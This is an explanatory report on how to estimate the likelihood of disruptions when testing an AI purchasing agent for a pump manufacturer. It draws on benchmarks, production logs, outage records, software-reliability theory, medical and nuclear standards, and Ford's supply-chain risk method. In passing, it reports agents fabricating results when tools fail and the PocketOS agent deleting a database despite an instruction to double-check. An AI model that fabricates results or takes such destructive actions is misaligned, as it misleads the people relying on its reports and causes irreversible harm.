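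But agents can also do badly when recovery is possible. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on ten sets of tasks that could still be solved by retrying or switching tools. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The researchers disrupted up to 40% of calls, a rate they describe as intentionally severe. Their smallest model completed 64% of tasks without faults, 53% when 5% of calls were disrupted, and 22% at the original rate. Agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* may have met even fewer faults because of the retries, so the fault rate may also explain some of the gap.

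The choice of models probably matters less than it seems. Iannillo and colleagues used two open-weight models, while the other study used 15 commercial ones, some from 2026. But 12 of those 15 scored 0.95 or higher, and five of the 15 date from 2024, so at least two of the 2024 models must have scored that high. Recent progress therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Scoring methods also differ, and in the MCP-Injector experiment the right behaviour sometimes scored badly. In a task that needed Google Maps, one agent said that its search tool was unavailable and offered to try another approach. It scored zero on every measure. In a unit-conversion task, another agent answered from memory without calling any tool and got 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Chen and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly when a task is impossible, so they measured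 success only on solvable tasks. Zhu and colleagues counted giving up as a recovery when no other route existed. If the purchasing agent told a buyer that the ordering tool was broken, it would fail completely under the MCP-Injector scoring but succeed under Zhu and colleagues' method.

Several explanations fit the existing results, and more than one is probably right. To separate these causes, researchers would have to run the same models on the same tasks and vary persistence, fault rate and scoring one at a time.

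### Logs that count every call

Unlike bug reports, a production log includes the calls that succeeded, so it can be used to calculate a failure rate. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes a platform on which agents help to build recommendation systems. Over 78 days the platform logged 1,624 tool calls, of which 78.6% succeeded. About 83 of the apparent failures correctly reported that some data weren't ready yet. If these aren't counted as failures, the failure rate falls from 21.4% to 16.3%. All 1,624 calls came from two developers' accounts, so neither rate would be a good estimate for another company.

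Error rates can also vary widely between tools in the same system. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking tasks, 11.0% of terminal commands returned an error, compared with 5.2% of searches for company filings and 0.3% of file operations. A single fault rate would be wrong for most tools. The agents wrote the terminal commands themselves, so some of these errors were their own mistakes. To estimate how likely a disruption is, a company has to separate failures in the agent's surroundings from the agent's own mistakes.

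Silent faults are harder to count because logs can record them as successes. In *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, one model's log showed 4 failures in 1,170 calls, but a call logged as successful can return incomplete data or use the wrong filter. The manufacturer's log would likewise record every reading of stale stock data as a success. Logs can also lead analysts to overcount failures. An earlier analysis of the EmailBench runs treated an empty list of failures as an error and concluded that every attempt by that model to move a batch of emails had failed.

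The best way to find silent faults is to compare a sample of results with the truth, for example by counting the bearings on the shelf. Asking a language model to read the log and label what went wrong takes less work but is less reliable. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that two AI judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.58) when they labelled agents' behaviour, but closely (0.91) when they compared answers with known correct ones.

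If the framework retries failed calls and logs only the final result, the log will also omit every fault that a retry fixed. For the purchasing agent, those hidden retries could be the dangerous ones, because they can place duplicate orders. The manufacturer should log every attempt, including those that are not reported to the agent.

### Outage histories

Other organisations have already recorded some disruptions. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled 5,868 outages at 30 providers of AI services between January 2025 and October 2026, mostly from status pages, where providers announce problems. At 17 companies that develop AI models, Wu counted 709 disruptions that lasted between one hour and one day, totalling about 2,590 hours.

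This is enough for a rough estimate of one of the manufacturer's eight disruptions, the model provider outage. If the records cover all 17 companies for the full 650 days, each company had about two such disruptions a month and spent about 1% of the time in one:

2,590 hours / (17 × 650 × 24 hours) ≈ 0.01

If the purchasing agent's 10,000 tasks a year were spread evenly over day and night, about 100 of them would fall within a disruption.

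The estimate depends on how candid the providers are, because each company writes its own status page. One that announces every small problem looks worse than one that announces few. An announced outage might also affect only one model or one region, and the manufacturer might not notice it. Still, the announced outages do seem to have affected users. On days with an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain fell by about a third, while programs already running kept trading as usual. The manufacturer could improve on the average by using its own provider's history and comparing it with its own log.

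Providers' internal records contain more detail about causes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) used Microsoft's records and found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in services that run language models. Such records can still omit a lot. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified 156 incidents, all of high severity. That sample can show what usually causes a serious outage, but it can't show how often two-minute interruptions occur, and those are long enough to interrupt an agent halfway through an order.

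### AI incident databases

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. They are the weakest of these sources for estimating likelihood, because an incident must pass through so many filters before it appears in them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition.

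Moderate differences at each filter multiply into a large difference in what reaches the database. Suppose, for illustration, that a dramatic incident has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters and a dull one has a 50% chance. Then about 53% of the dramatic incidents reach the database but only 1.6% of the dull ones, so the database over-represents dramatic incidents relative to dull ones by a factor of 34. The PocketOS deletion became public because the company's founder wrote about it. A duplicate order for bearings that the accounts department reverses would probably not get past the third filter.

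*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on English-language media, which prefer surprising or controversial stories, and that people submit only a small fraction of the incidents the media cover. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which studied 1,901 incidents, notes that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

Changes in incident counts over time are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases. When AI attracts more public attention, people report more incidents even if no more have happened. As AI becomes routine, each incident attracts less coverage, and more go unreported. A doubling of reported agent failures in a year could therefore mean more failures, more agents in use or just more interest from journalists.

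These databases are still a good source of scenarios and evidence about severity. One well-documented deletion justifies testing how an agent responds to a credential mismatch, however often such mismatches occur. The databases help much less with disruptions that have not yet happened to anyone. If no software update has ever switched quantities from single units to boxes of 100, every log, outage history and database will contain zero cases, which in a limited record can at best put an upper bound on the likelihood.

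## What if the likelihood of a software failure cannot be estimated?

The pump manufacturer's ordering tool has had 60 updates in five years, and none changed what a quantity means. (All the company's figures here are illustrative.) The company would like to conclude from this record that a future update is very unlikely to change it. Whether the record supports that conclusion depends on how software fails, which is different from how a bearing fails.

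### Why software does not fail like a worn part

Engineers can estimate how long bearings will last by running a thousand of them until they wear out, since the spread of lifetimes will also apply to the next thousand. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that software does not wear out. Its flaws are there from the first day, so in one sense a program is either correct or incorrect. It seems to fail at random because its inputs arrive unpredictably.

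Suppose the ordering tool drops every order whose part number contains a slash, and one order in 2,000 has such a number. The tool will appear to have a failure rate of 1 in 2,000. If the engineering department starts putting slashes in all new part numbers, the rate will jump, even though nobody has changed the software. This is a systematic failure, meaning that a design flaw causes it and it recurs whenever its triggering conditions do. Ladkin notes in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (2011) that engineers regard all software failures as systematic.

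A spare copy of the ordering tool gives no protection, because every copy has the same flaw and will fail on the same input. Identical bearings, by contrast, wear out on different days. Having separate teams write programs for the same job helps less than one might hope. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites experiments in which such programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer.

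Each update also changes the software that the company has been measuring. If the tool handled 100,000 calls correctly before last night's update, that record describes the previous version. Even a repair can make the tool less reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the new version for a long time.

Software often fails because of a particular combination of events, not because some stress gets too high. A shelf that holds 100 kilograms will also hold 90, but an ordering tool that recovers from an hour-long outage might still fail after a 30-second one, because only the short outage leaves a half-finished request open. Testers therefore can't assume that the harshest version of a scenario covers the milder ones.

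### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system has an unknown probability p of failing in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To get a 95% upper bound, testers look for the value of p at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

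p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, testers who see no failures in 1,000 runs can say that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. They can't say that the rate is close to 0.3%, since it might be zero.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Cost at 45 cents a run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | $9 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $450 |
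| 10,000 | 0.03% | $4,500 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | $1.35 million |

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, so 1,000 clean runs leave open a rate of up to 0.3%. For an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a year, that rate would mean 30 failures a year, so 1,000 clean runs are weak evidence if each failure is expensive. A rate of one in a million would mean one failure a century, but the company would need about 3 million clean runs to show it, or 300 years of normal work. A single failure in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

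Requirements in aviation are far stricter. Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Seeing one failure would take more than a million years on average when testing a single copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

Finding and fixing bugs during the test doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, so the ones that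 remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also approached the problem from the other side, by asking what someone with no prior opinion should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. The chance of a further t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the odds of another 1,000 are therefore even. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million hours without a failure must already believe, before testing, that the software is that reliable.

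### Treating the failure as certain

Makers of medical devices faced this problem early, because regulators expected them to multiply probability by severity and nobody could estimate the probability. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, therefore required manufacturers to assume a probability of 100% for any software malfunction that could lead to a hazard. Severity then determined the software's safety class. Software was in class C if it could contribute to death or serious injury, class B if it could contribute only to a lesser injury, and class A if it could cause no injury. A higher class meant stricter development and more documentation.

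IEC's technical report *Medical device software* (IEC/TR 80002-1, 2009) explains that nobody can accurately estimate the probability of software failures because they are systematic. Analysts should therefore focus on finding out which malfunctions could be dangerous, and will usually have to judge the resulting risks by severity alone.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a similar approach in its *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (2005), under which manufacturers graded their software by the injury it could cause if no safeguards existed, assuming the worst reasonably foreseeable outcome. Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), a guide from the association of European certifiers, says this grade also covers likelihood, but the FDA's definition refers only to severity.

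Both sets of rules have since changed. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) introduced what the committee called a risk-based approach to the safety classes. When manufacturers choose a class, they still assume that the software will fail, but safeguards outside the software now count for more. Under the 2006 edition, only a hardware safeguard could lower the class, and only by one level. LDRA, which sells software testing tools, says a decision tree has replaced that step. A second edition is in preparation, and IntuitionLabs reports a proposal for it to include two levels of rigour.

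| Document | How manufacturers treat the likelihood of a software failure |
|---|---|
| FDA guidance, 2005 | Leave it out and grade by severity, before safeguards |
| IEC 62304, 2006 edition | Assume 100% for any malfunction that could lead to a hazard |
| IEC technical report, 2009 | Usually leave it out and judge by severity |
| IEC 62304, as amended in 2015 | Assume 100% when choosing the safety class |
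| FDA guidance, 2023 | Ask whether a failure could create a "probable" risk of death or serious injury, before safeguards |

The 2023 guidance gives likelihood a small role by using the word "probable" to exclude purely hypothetical risks. This addresses a complaint that one manufacturer sent to Team-NB. The manufacturer wrote that auditors could always think of some very improbable way for diagnostic software to hurt a patient, and would then put the software in class C because only the consequences counted.

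The pump manufacturer can use this approach to choose tests. If it assumes that a software failure will happen within the year, every likelihood threshold becomes a severity threshold. Under the company's earlier frequency-consequence line, a scenario with a likelihood of 100% qualifies for testing if it would cost more than about $21,500. The faulty update, which would cost $50,000, did not qualify when the company put its likelihood at 20% a year, but it qualifies under this assumption.

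### What is left to estimate

Harm isn't certain even if the software is certain to fail. Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications* describes the opposite belief as one of the field's most common misunderstandings. Medical risk analysts split the probability of harm into two parts. *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), a discussion among regulatory specialists, defines P₁ as the probability that a hazardous situation arises and P₂ as the probability that the situation leads to harm. The software failure is only one step towards the hazardous situation, so analysts can set its probability to 100% and still estimate the probabilities of the other steps.

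Suppose an update makes the agent order 500 boxes of bearings instead of 500 bearings. The buyer who approves large orders misses the mistake 20% of the time, and the supplier ships before anyone can cancel in half of those cases. The chance of harm, given the faulty update, is

1 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10

At a cost of $50,000, the expected loss is $5,000 for each such update. Suppose a different fault makes the tool report success without placing an order. A production stoppage would cost $200,000, but buyers count the stock every week and would miss the shortage only 1% of the time, so the expected loss is $2,000. The lost order would rank first on severity alone, but including the probabilities of the later steps reverses the ranking. The company can measure those probabilities, for example by slipping a few wrong orders into the approval queue.

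The safeguards have to be independent of the failure they are meant to catch. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, explains that a component that monitors another part of the same software can reduce risk but can't lower the safety class. A separate system on its own hardware or a person who checks the result can lower it. By that standard, a spending limit at the manufacturer's bank would count as a safeguard, but an instruction telling the agent to double-check quantities would not. The PocketOS agent had a comparable instruction when it deleted the database.

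### An objection from makers of standalone software

In an infusion pump, a mechanical valve may stop an overdose even if the software fails completely, but a program that runs on an ordinary computer has no such valve. The Johner Institute gives the example of software that tells a doctor which medicine to prescribe. If analysts assume that it nearly always displays the wrong one, the patient's chance of harm depends only on whether somebody notices and how well the patient tolerates the drug. Johner puts that chance between 1% and just under 100%, which would rarely be acceptable. Under this assumption, almost no standalone medical program could go on sale, however well built.

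Georg Heidenreich, who took part in the standards group's discussions, replied that "this 100% assumption is used for the safety classification only", not for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Under the Team-NB guide, which Heidenreich helped to draft, probability is likewise considered when judging whether a risk is acceptable but not when assigning the safety class. The 2015 amendment added to the standard that the 100% assumption applies only to safety classification.

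The reply removes the contradiction, but a manufacturer still needs a number to show that its risk is acceptable. Johner suggests that new software can claim at most one failure in 100 uses if its makers followed good practice and tested nearly all the code, and that proven software should do at least ten times better. Johner doesn't derive these figures, but they are modest enough to check. By the rule of three, the first requires about 300 representative runs without a failure, and the second about 3,000.

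The pump manufacturer needs the same separation. It can assume that the update will be faulty when it decides what to test, but not when it decides whether to launch, because under that assumption it would never launch anything.

Mixing assumed and estimated likelihoods also distorts a ranking. A research report for ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, describes risk models in which most figures are best estimates but the software figures are deliberately pessimistic, so software failures artificially dominate the results. If the manufacturer enters every software fault at 100% and the factory closure at 1%, software will fill the top of its list whatever the real risks are. The manufacturer should rank scenarios with assumed likelihoods separately from those with estimated ones.

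### Common-cause failure in nuclear controls

A reactor's protection system has several channels, so that one can fail without consequences. If all of them run the same program, a single flaw can disable them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The NRC does not rely on a probability to rule this out. Under a 1993 policy, applicants assume that a software flaw disables the digital protection during each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the plant couldn't handle the accident safely, they have to provide another means of protection, such as a simpler backup system that the same flaw can't affect.

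The NRC treats such a coincidence as unlikely, so applicants may use realistic rather than worst-case assumptions for the rest of the analysis. In 2023 the commissioners also agreed to let applicants use risk estimates to justify other solutions. Under the medical rule, a device maker gets a class that determines how carefully it must develop the software. The NRC policy instead requires a reactor designer to show that the plant survives a specific combination of events, which is already very close to a stress test. The manufacturer could likewise assume, for each of its supply disruptions, that the ordering tool has also failed, and check whether staff could still buy parts.

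British practice has relied more on numbers. Ladkin mentions a nuclear industry claim limit of 1 in 100,000 per operating hour for common-cause faults, which means that nobody may claim a lower probability, however good the evidence looks. Requirements have meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B power station had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and a later British design aimed for once in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found it discouraging that the methods for checking such claims had not improved to match.

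### The case for putting a number on it

Software reliability can still be measured in some cases. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that engineers could often predict it accurately when the required reliability was modest, and that later use had confirmed some predictions made from tests. Such measurements apply to a fixed program in a fixed pattern of use. In Ladkin's example, nearly 500,000 hours without a failure would justify 99% confidence in an average of 100,000 hours between failures, but only if the version never changes, future inputs resemble past ones and nobody has overlooked a failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the committee behind IEC 61508 recommends testing with randomly drawn inputs but concedes that this can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

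Readers of the 1993 paper often took it to mean that no one could ever claim a likelihood of failure below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini denied having set such a fixed limit. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for, and it had moved as computers became cheaper. Butler and Finelli had already found one favourable case, in which 1.3 years of testing could show that a system meets the aviation target. That system receives only one input a day but can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second.

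The purchasing agent comes close to that case. It handles about 27 tasks a day, and the company can run many simulated tasks at once. If each takes a minute and a thousand run in parallel, 3 million runs take 50 hours. The $1.35 million cost is a bigger obstacle than the time, and the simulator's quality may be a bigger one still. Littlewood and Strigini warn that once many tests are easy to run, the main doubt is whether the test environment and the program that checks the answers are trustworthy. A checker that misses one failure in ten at random raises the bound only from 3/n to 3.3/n, but a checker that never notices wrong units provides no evidence about them, even after 3 million runs.

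#### Conservative Bayesian methods

A Bayesian analysis combines test results with a prior belief, so a company could also count evidence such as a careful code review. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, but few people hold such detailed beliefs. With conservative Bayesian methods, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses the prior that fits them and is least favourable to the system.

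Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an ordering tool has no flaw that the company's orders could trigger. The assessor has no view on how bad the tool would be otherwise. The company wants to know whether the failure rate is at most b. The least favourable assumption puts the remaining 10% of belief just above b, because a much higher rate would probably have produced a failure during the test. If θ is the assessor's initial confidence, then after n clean runs the confidence that the rate is at most b is at least

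θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ)

For b = 0.001 and 1,000 clean runs, this gives

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.96

Without the prior belief, the same runs would support a bound of 0.001 with only 63% confidence. But for a bound of one in a million, the thousand runs leave confidence at 90%, where the assessor started. The method makes good use of moderate evidence and shows when the conclusion rests on the prior alone. It can't justify the 90%, which has to come from the code review or expert estimates.

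#### A simple check beside a complex system

Ladkin also describes an approach by Littlewood and Rushby that suits agents well. A complex channel does the work, and a much simpler one only has to bring the system to a safe state. The simple channel may be small enough that engineers can argue it has no flaws at all. If P_A is the chance that the complex channel fails, P_B the chance that the simple one has a flaw, and C the chance that something defeats both, then the chance that the whole system fails is at most

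C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

Suppose the agent is the complex channel and a short program that blocks any order larger than three months' use is the simple one. If P_A and P_B are each 1 in 1,000, their product is one in a million. If C is 1 in 100,000, the total is about 11 in a million, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. The faulty update is such a cause. If the blocking program reads the same quantity field as the agent, it will read 500 where the supplier sees 50,000, and let the order through. A limit on the invoice total would still block the order.

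### The faulty update and the provider outage

The company's 60 clean updates give an upper bound of about 5% per update. With 12 updates a year, that allows up to a 45% chance of at least one that changes the unit. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the next project of a developer with n successes and no failures, if nobody has any prior opinion:

chance of another success = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

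The chance that the next update leaves the unit unchanged is 61/62, or 98.4%. The same reasoning gives a 16% chance that at least one of a year's 12 updates will change it. This is probably too pessimistic, because the formula starts from the assumption that a 90% fault rate is as plausible as a 1% rate.

Counting all 60 updates may overstate the evidence, however. Littlewood and Strigini stress that such reasoning works only if the past cases resemble the new one, and they knew of no good way to measure resemblance for software. Most of the 60 updates may have changed colours or fixed spelling. If only four involved the format of an order, the upper bound is 53% per update. This record is compatible with the company's earlier figure of 20% a year and with a figure a thousand times smaller. It makes more sense to assume that a faulty update occurs and test what happens next, perhaps with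 several versions of the fault, such as a changed unit, currency or date format.

The company doesn't need this assumption for the outage at the model provider. A software flaw may cause that too, but outages are common enough that the company can count them without knowing the cause. The status-page records that Wu compiled imply about 24 disruptions of an hour or more per provider per year. If each purchasing task takes five minutes, the agent is busy about 9.5% of the time, so around 2.3 tasks a year will be under way when an outage begins. If one interruption in ten falls between placing an order and recording it, the dangerous case occurs about once in four years. The company can compare this estimate with any of its thresholds.

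The records are less useful for estimating how often the main model and the fallback fail at the same time, or how often a provider changes a model without taking it offline. A change of that kind doesn't appear on a status page, and the agent may start to handle some orders differently.

### The agent's own errors

A fault in the ordering tool and a mistake by the agent can produce the same wrong order, but they require different amounts of testing. Given the same faulty update, the tool misreads the quantity every time, so one run shows what it does. The agent may notice the strange total in one run and miss it in the next, so the testers need repeated runs to measure its conditional failure rate.

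The rule of three also applies to those runs. If the agent handles a port closure correctly in all 20 runs, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%. To bring that upper bound below 1%, the testers would need about 300 runs without a failure, which would cost $135.

The result covers only the conditions in the test. An agent can have systematic weaknesses, such as misreading every delivery date written with the day before the month. If all 300 runs use suppliers that write the month first, neither those runs nor more like them will reveal the weakness. Varying the suppliers, dates and wording between runs would give the testers a better chance of finding it. The bound would then apply to the average failure rate across those variations, so one rare variation could still fail every time.

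The count of clean runs must also restart with each new version of the model, just as it does after an update to the ordering tool. The company can reuse its scenarios, but the 300 clean runs count only for the old model. If the provider replaces the model every few months, the company should budget for repeating the whole set each time, and it should run the scenarios with the worst consequences before the new model places any real orders.

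## How can supply disruptions be chosen when their likelihood is unknown?

The pump manufacturer can assume that a software update will go wrong and test what its agent does next. Doing the same for a halt in deliveries from each of its 200 suppliers would take far too many tests. (All the company's figures are illustrative.) Most of the suppliers' factories have never closed, so the company can't use closure rates to shorten the list. But it can work out how much each closure would cost and rank the suppliers by that amount.

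Ford, with help from researchers at MIT, found a way to assess supply disruptions without first estimating their likelihood. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a company that supplied one of Ford's suppliers, and Ford had to stop worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines. Its direct suppliers alone had about 4,400 sites, and managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of them would take two or three years, by which time it would be out of date. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a quicker method. A computer model removes one site at a time and calculates how much Ford would lose if it responded as well as possible. Ford then considers how likely that site is to close.

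### How the calculation works

The method uses four quantities. Time to recover is how long a disrupted supplier or service takes to return to full function. Time to survive is how long the wider system can run without loss during the disruption. Performance impact is the total loss over the time to recover, assuming the best available response. A company can measure it in units, sales or profit. The risk-exposure index is a site's performance impact divided by the largest performance impact in the analysis, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

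To find the best response, the model tries moving stock, buying from other sources and idling the plants where a stoppage costs least. In its simplest form, it minimises

total loss = Σ fⱼ × lⱼ

where lⱼ is the number of units of product j that the company fails to supply, and fⱼ is the profit on each. Production and lost units together have to account for all the demand that stock can't meet:

production of j + lⱼ ≥ dⱼ × t − sⱼ

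Each plant that is still working can produce no more than its capacity allows:

production at plant i ≤ cᵢ × t

Here t is the time to recover, dⱼ is daily demand, sⱼ is stock and cᵢ is daily capacity. A larger version of the model also tracks the parts that go into each product, so that one missing part limits output.

A company that makes one product and has no other source for a part can do the calculation by hand. It loses d × t − s units, and its stock lasts s/d days, which is the time to survive. Multiplying the lost units by the profit on each gives

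f × (d × t − s) = (t − s/d) × (f × d)

The loss is the number of uncovered days (time to recover minus time to survive) times the daily loss. If the company can survive longer than the supplier needs to recover, the loss is zero. The manufacturer applies this formula to three suppliers.

| Supplier | Time to recover | Time to survive | Daily loss | Performance impact | Risk-exposure index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
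| A | 14 days | 20 days | $100,000 | $0 | 0 |
| B | 30 days | 5 days | $40,000 | $1,000,000 | 1.0 |
| C | 3 days | 1 day | $400,000 | $800,000 | 0.8 |

A day without supplier C costs ten times as much as a day without supplier B, but B ranks higher because a disruption there leaves 25 days uncovered, compared with only two for C.

This ranking depends on the recovery times, which Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn suppliers may underestimate. If C needs four days instead of three, its impact rises to $1.2 million and it ranks above B. Supplier A could take six days longer than it promised without costing the manufacturer anything. Ford therefore begins with the time to survive, which doesn't depend on a supplier's promise. It then questions suppliers closely about their recovery times only where the time to survive is short. That time was less than a week for many of Ford's suppliers.

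### Does the cause of a closure matter?

Simchi-Levi and colleagues argue that the impact of a disruption often depends on how long it lasts, whatever caused it. A factory that ships nothing for 14 days leaves the buyer with the same shortage whether the cause was a fire or a strike, and often with the same options for responding. A single 14-day closure scenario can therefore represent dozens of causes, without anyone estimating the probability of each. This also prevents the splitting problem described earlier, in which an analyst makes a closure look negligible by listing its causes separately.

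Supplier A is a good test of the argument. The manufacturer has eight days' stock of A's part, and a backup supplier can provide 60% of what it needs each day. With the backup delivering, the stock shrinks at only 40% of the normal rate and lasts

8 / (1 − 0.6) = 20 days

A fire that closes A for 14 days therefore costs nothing. But if the backup's factory is beside the same river as A and a flood closes both for 14 days, the stock runs out after eight days and the other six cost $600,000. Both disruptions last 14 days, so the difference in cost here comes from their cause.

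The model can represent the flood because it allows several sites to close at once, but someone first has to suspect that the two factories share a risk. Ford could hardly check every combination, since the 4,534 sites in one of its analyses form more than ten million pairs. In some applications, Ford treats all the sites in a region as one, then looks at them individually. The manufacturer could do the same with suppliers that share a port or a foundry.

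How long a closure lasts also depends on its cause. Simchi-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that a site may need a different time to recover from damaged tooling than from a process fault. A supplier that recovers from a strike in two weeks might need a year after an earthquake. Whoever enters "14 days" in the table has already decided which causes to take seriously, so the method still requires some judgement about likelihood.

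The cause of a disruption also matters because it changes what the AI agent sees. After a fire, the supplier will probably cancel its orders and say why. A supplier close to bankruptcy might keep accepting orders and ship nothing. Under new sanctions, the agent may have to stop ordering even though the supplier is willing to deliver. An agent could handle one of these well and another badly, so testers should run the same length of closure with several sets of warning signs.

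### What Ford found

One run of the model covered the 4,534 sites that supported Ford's North American assembly plants. Closing any one of 2,773 sites (61%) would not have changed the number of vehicles Ford sold. Another 408 sites (9%) would have had a very high impact if closed. The remaining 1,353 were in between, and more than half of those would have had a very low impact.

The amount Ford spent at a site did not indicate how much profit it would lose if the site closed. Some of the largest potential losses involved cheap, standard parts. One was a sensor used in many vehicles, which Ford's purchasing staff had given little attention because they spent so little on it. Ford was also monitoring more than 400 sites whose closure would hardly have mattered. A tester who halts the manufacturer's biggest supplier because it seems important could make the same mistake.

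The exact counts should be treated with some caution because Simchi-Levi and colleagues disguised Ford's data. They also give the number of sites with some impact as 2,600 elsewhere, although this run implies 1,761. They don't explain the difference, which might come from changes in stock levels or the range of plants covered. The benefits they report are mostly changes in where Ford directs its attention. They don't compare the model's predictions with losses from a real closure, so the study is better evidence that the method is practical than that its figures are accurate.

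### Choosing tests for the agent

Performance impact assumes the best available response, which an agent may not find. A closure at Supplier A has no impact only if someone orders from the backup. If the agent keeps reordering from the closed factory, the stock runs out after eight days and the company loses $600,000, just as it would in the flood.

To choose tests for the agent, the manufacturer should therefore do the calculation twice, once with the best response and once with no response. Supplier B is the only source of its part, so the response makes no difference. Supplier C's one day of survival comes from borrowing parts from a sister plant, so if the agent doesn't arrange that, all three days are uncovered.

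| Supplier | Loss with the best response | Loss with no response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| B | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| C | $800,000 | $1,200,000 | $400,000 |

The difference is the avoidable loss, which is what counts as severity when testing the agent, and ranking the suppliers by it reverses their order. Supplier A, which looked harmless, is now the most useful one to test. Supplier B should be the first to get extra stock or a second source, but closing it in a test would reveal little about the agent unless the agent can make matters worse by buying unsuitable parts elsewhere.

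### Treating the agent's services as suppliers

An agent also depends on its model provider and its data feeds, and these can go into the same table as the suppliers.

| Dependency | Time to recover | Time to survive | Daily loss | Performance impact | Risk-exposure index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider: outage | 1 day | 10 days | $50,000 | $0 | 0 |
| Model provider: model withdrawn | 15 days | 10 days | $50,000 | $250,000 | 0.25 |
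| Stock data feed | 7 days | 4 days | $60,000 | $180,000 | 0.18 |

Staff can place urgent orders by hand for ten days before the backlog starts to delay production, so a day-long outage causes no delay. If the provider withdraws the model, the company needs 15 days to choose and test a replacement, and the backlog would delay production during the last five.

For the stock feed, the time to recover includes the wait for the clerk's weekly check. A daily check would reduce the impact to zero and would probably be cheaper than any test.

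These dependencies can also shorten the time to survive for other disruptions in the table. If supplier A closes while the agent is out of service and nobody else thinks of the backup, the company survives 8 days instead of 20. That combination is worth testing with the staff as well as the agent.

The formula works when a service stops, because the harm grows the longer the outage lasts, but it works badly for faults that can do all their damage in one order, such as the update that turns single units into boxes of 100. The company can keep assuming that such faults will occur.

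### The risk of preparing for near-impossible events

Ranking by impact can direct effort to events that will almost certainly never happen. Suppose supplier B closes for 30 days once in 500 years, while supplier C stops for three days every other year. The expected loss is $2,000 a year for B and $400,000 for C, yet B has the higher risk-exposure index.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues postpone the question of likelihood until they have the model's results. Ford then combines those results with other indicators, such as each supplier's financial health and delivery record. Postponing the question reduces the work, because Ford can concentrate on 408 sites instead of 4,534. For each of those sites, Ford may only need to judge whether the likelihood of a disruption is above the break-even likelihood, the level at which a test or safeguard becomes worth its cost.

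In *Disruption risk mitigation in supply chains*, Gao, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2019) put probabilities back into the calculation. They object that the original analysis closes one site at a time and treats recovery times as fixed. Their model uses each supplier's probability of failure and the correlations between failures to work out where to hold spare stock, with the aim of limiting the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. Many patterns of failure can fit the same probabilities and correlations, so the model assumes the least favourable one.

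A test of the new model used an internet company with nine suppliers and four markets. One plan placed stock so that the company would lose no sales if any single supplier failed. The other plans cost the same but were made with the new model. In simulations, the single-failure plan lost 0.96 units of sales on average, compared with 0.54 to 0.56 for the new plans. In the worst 10% of cases, it lost 5.2 units and the others lost about 3.5.

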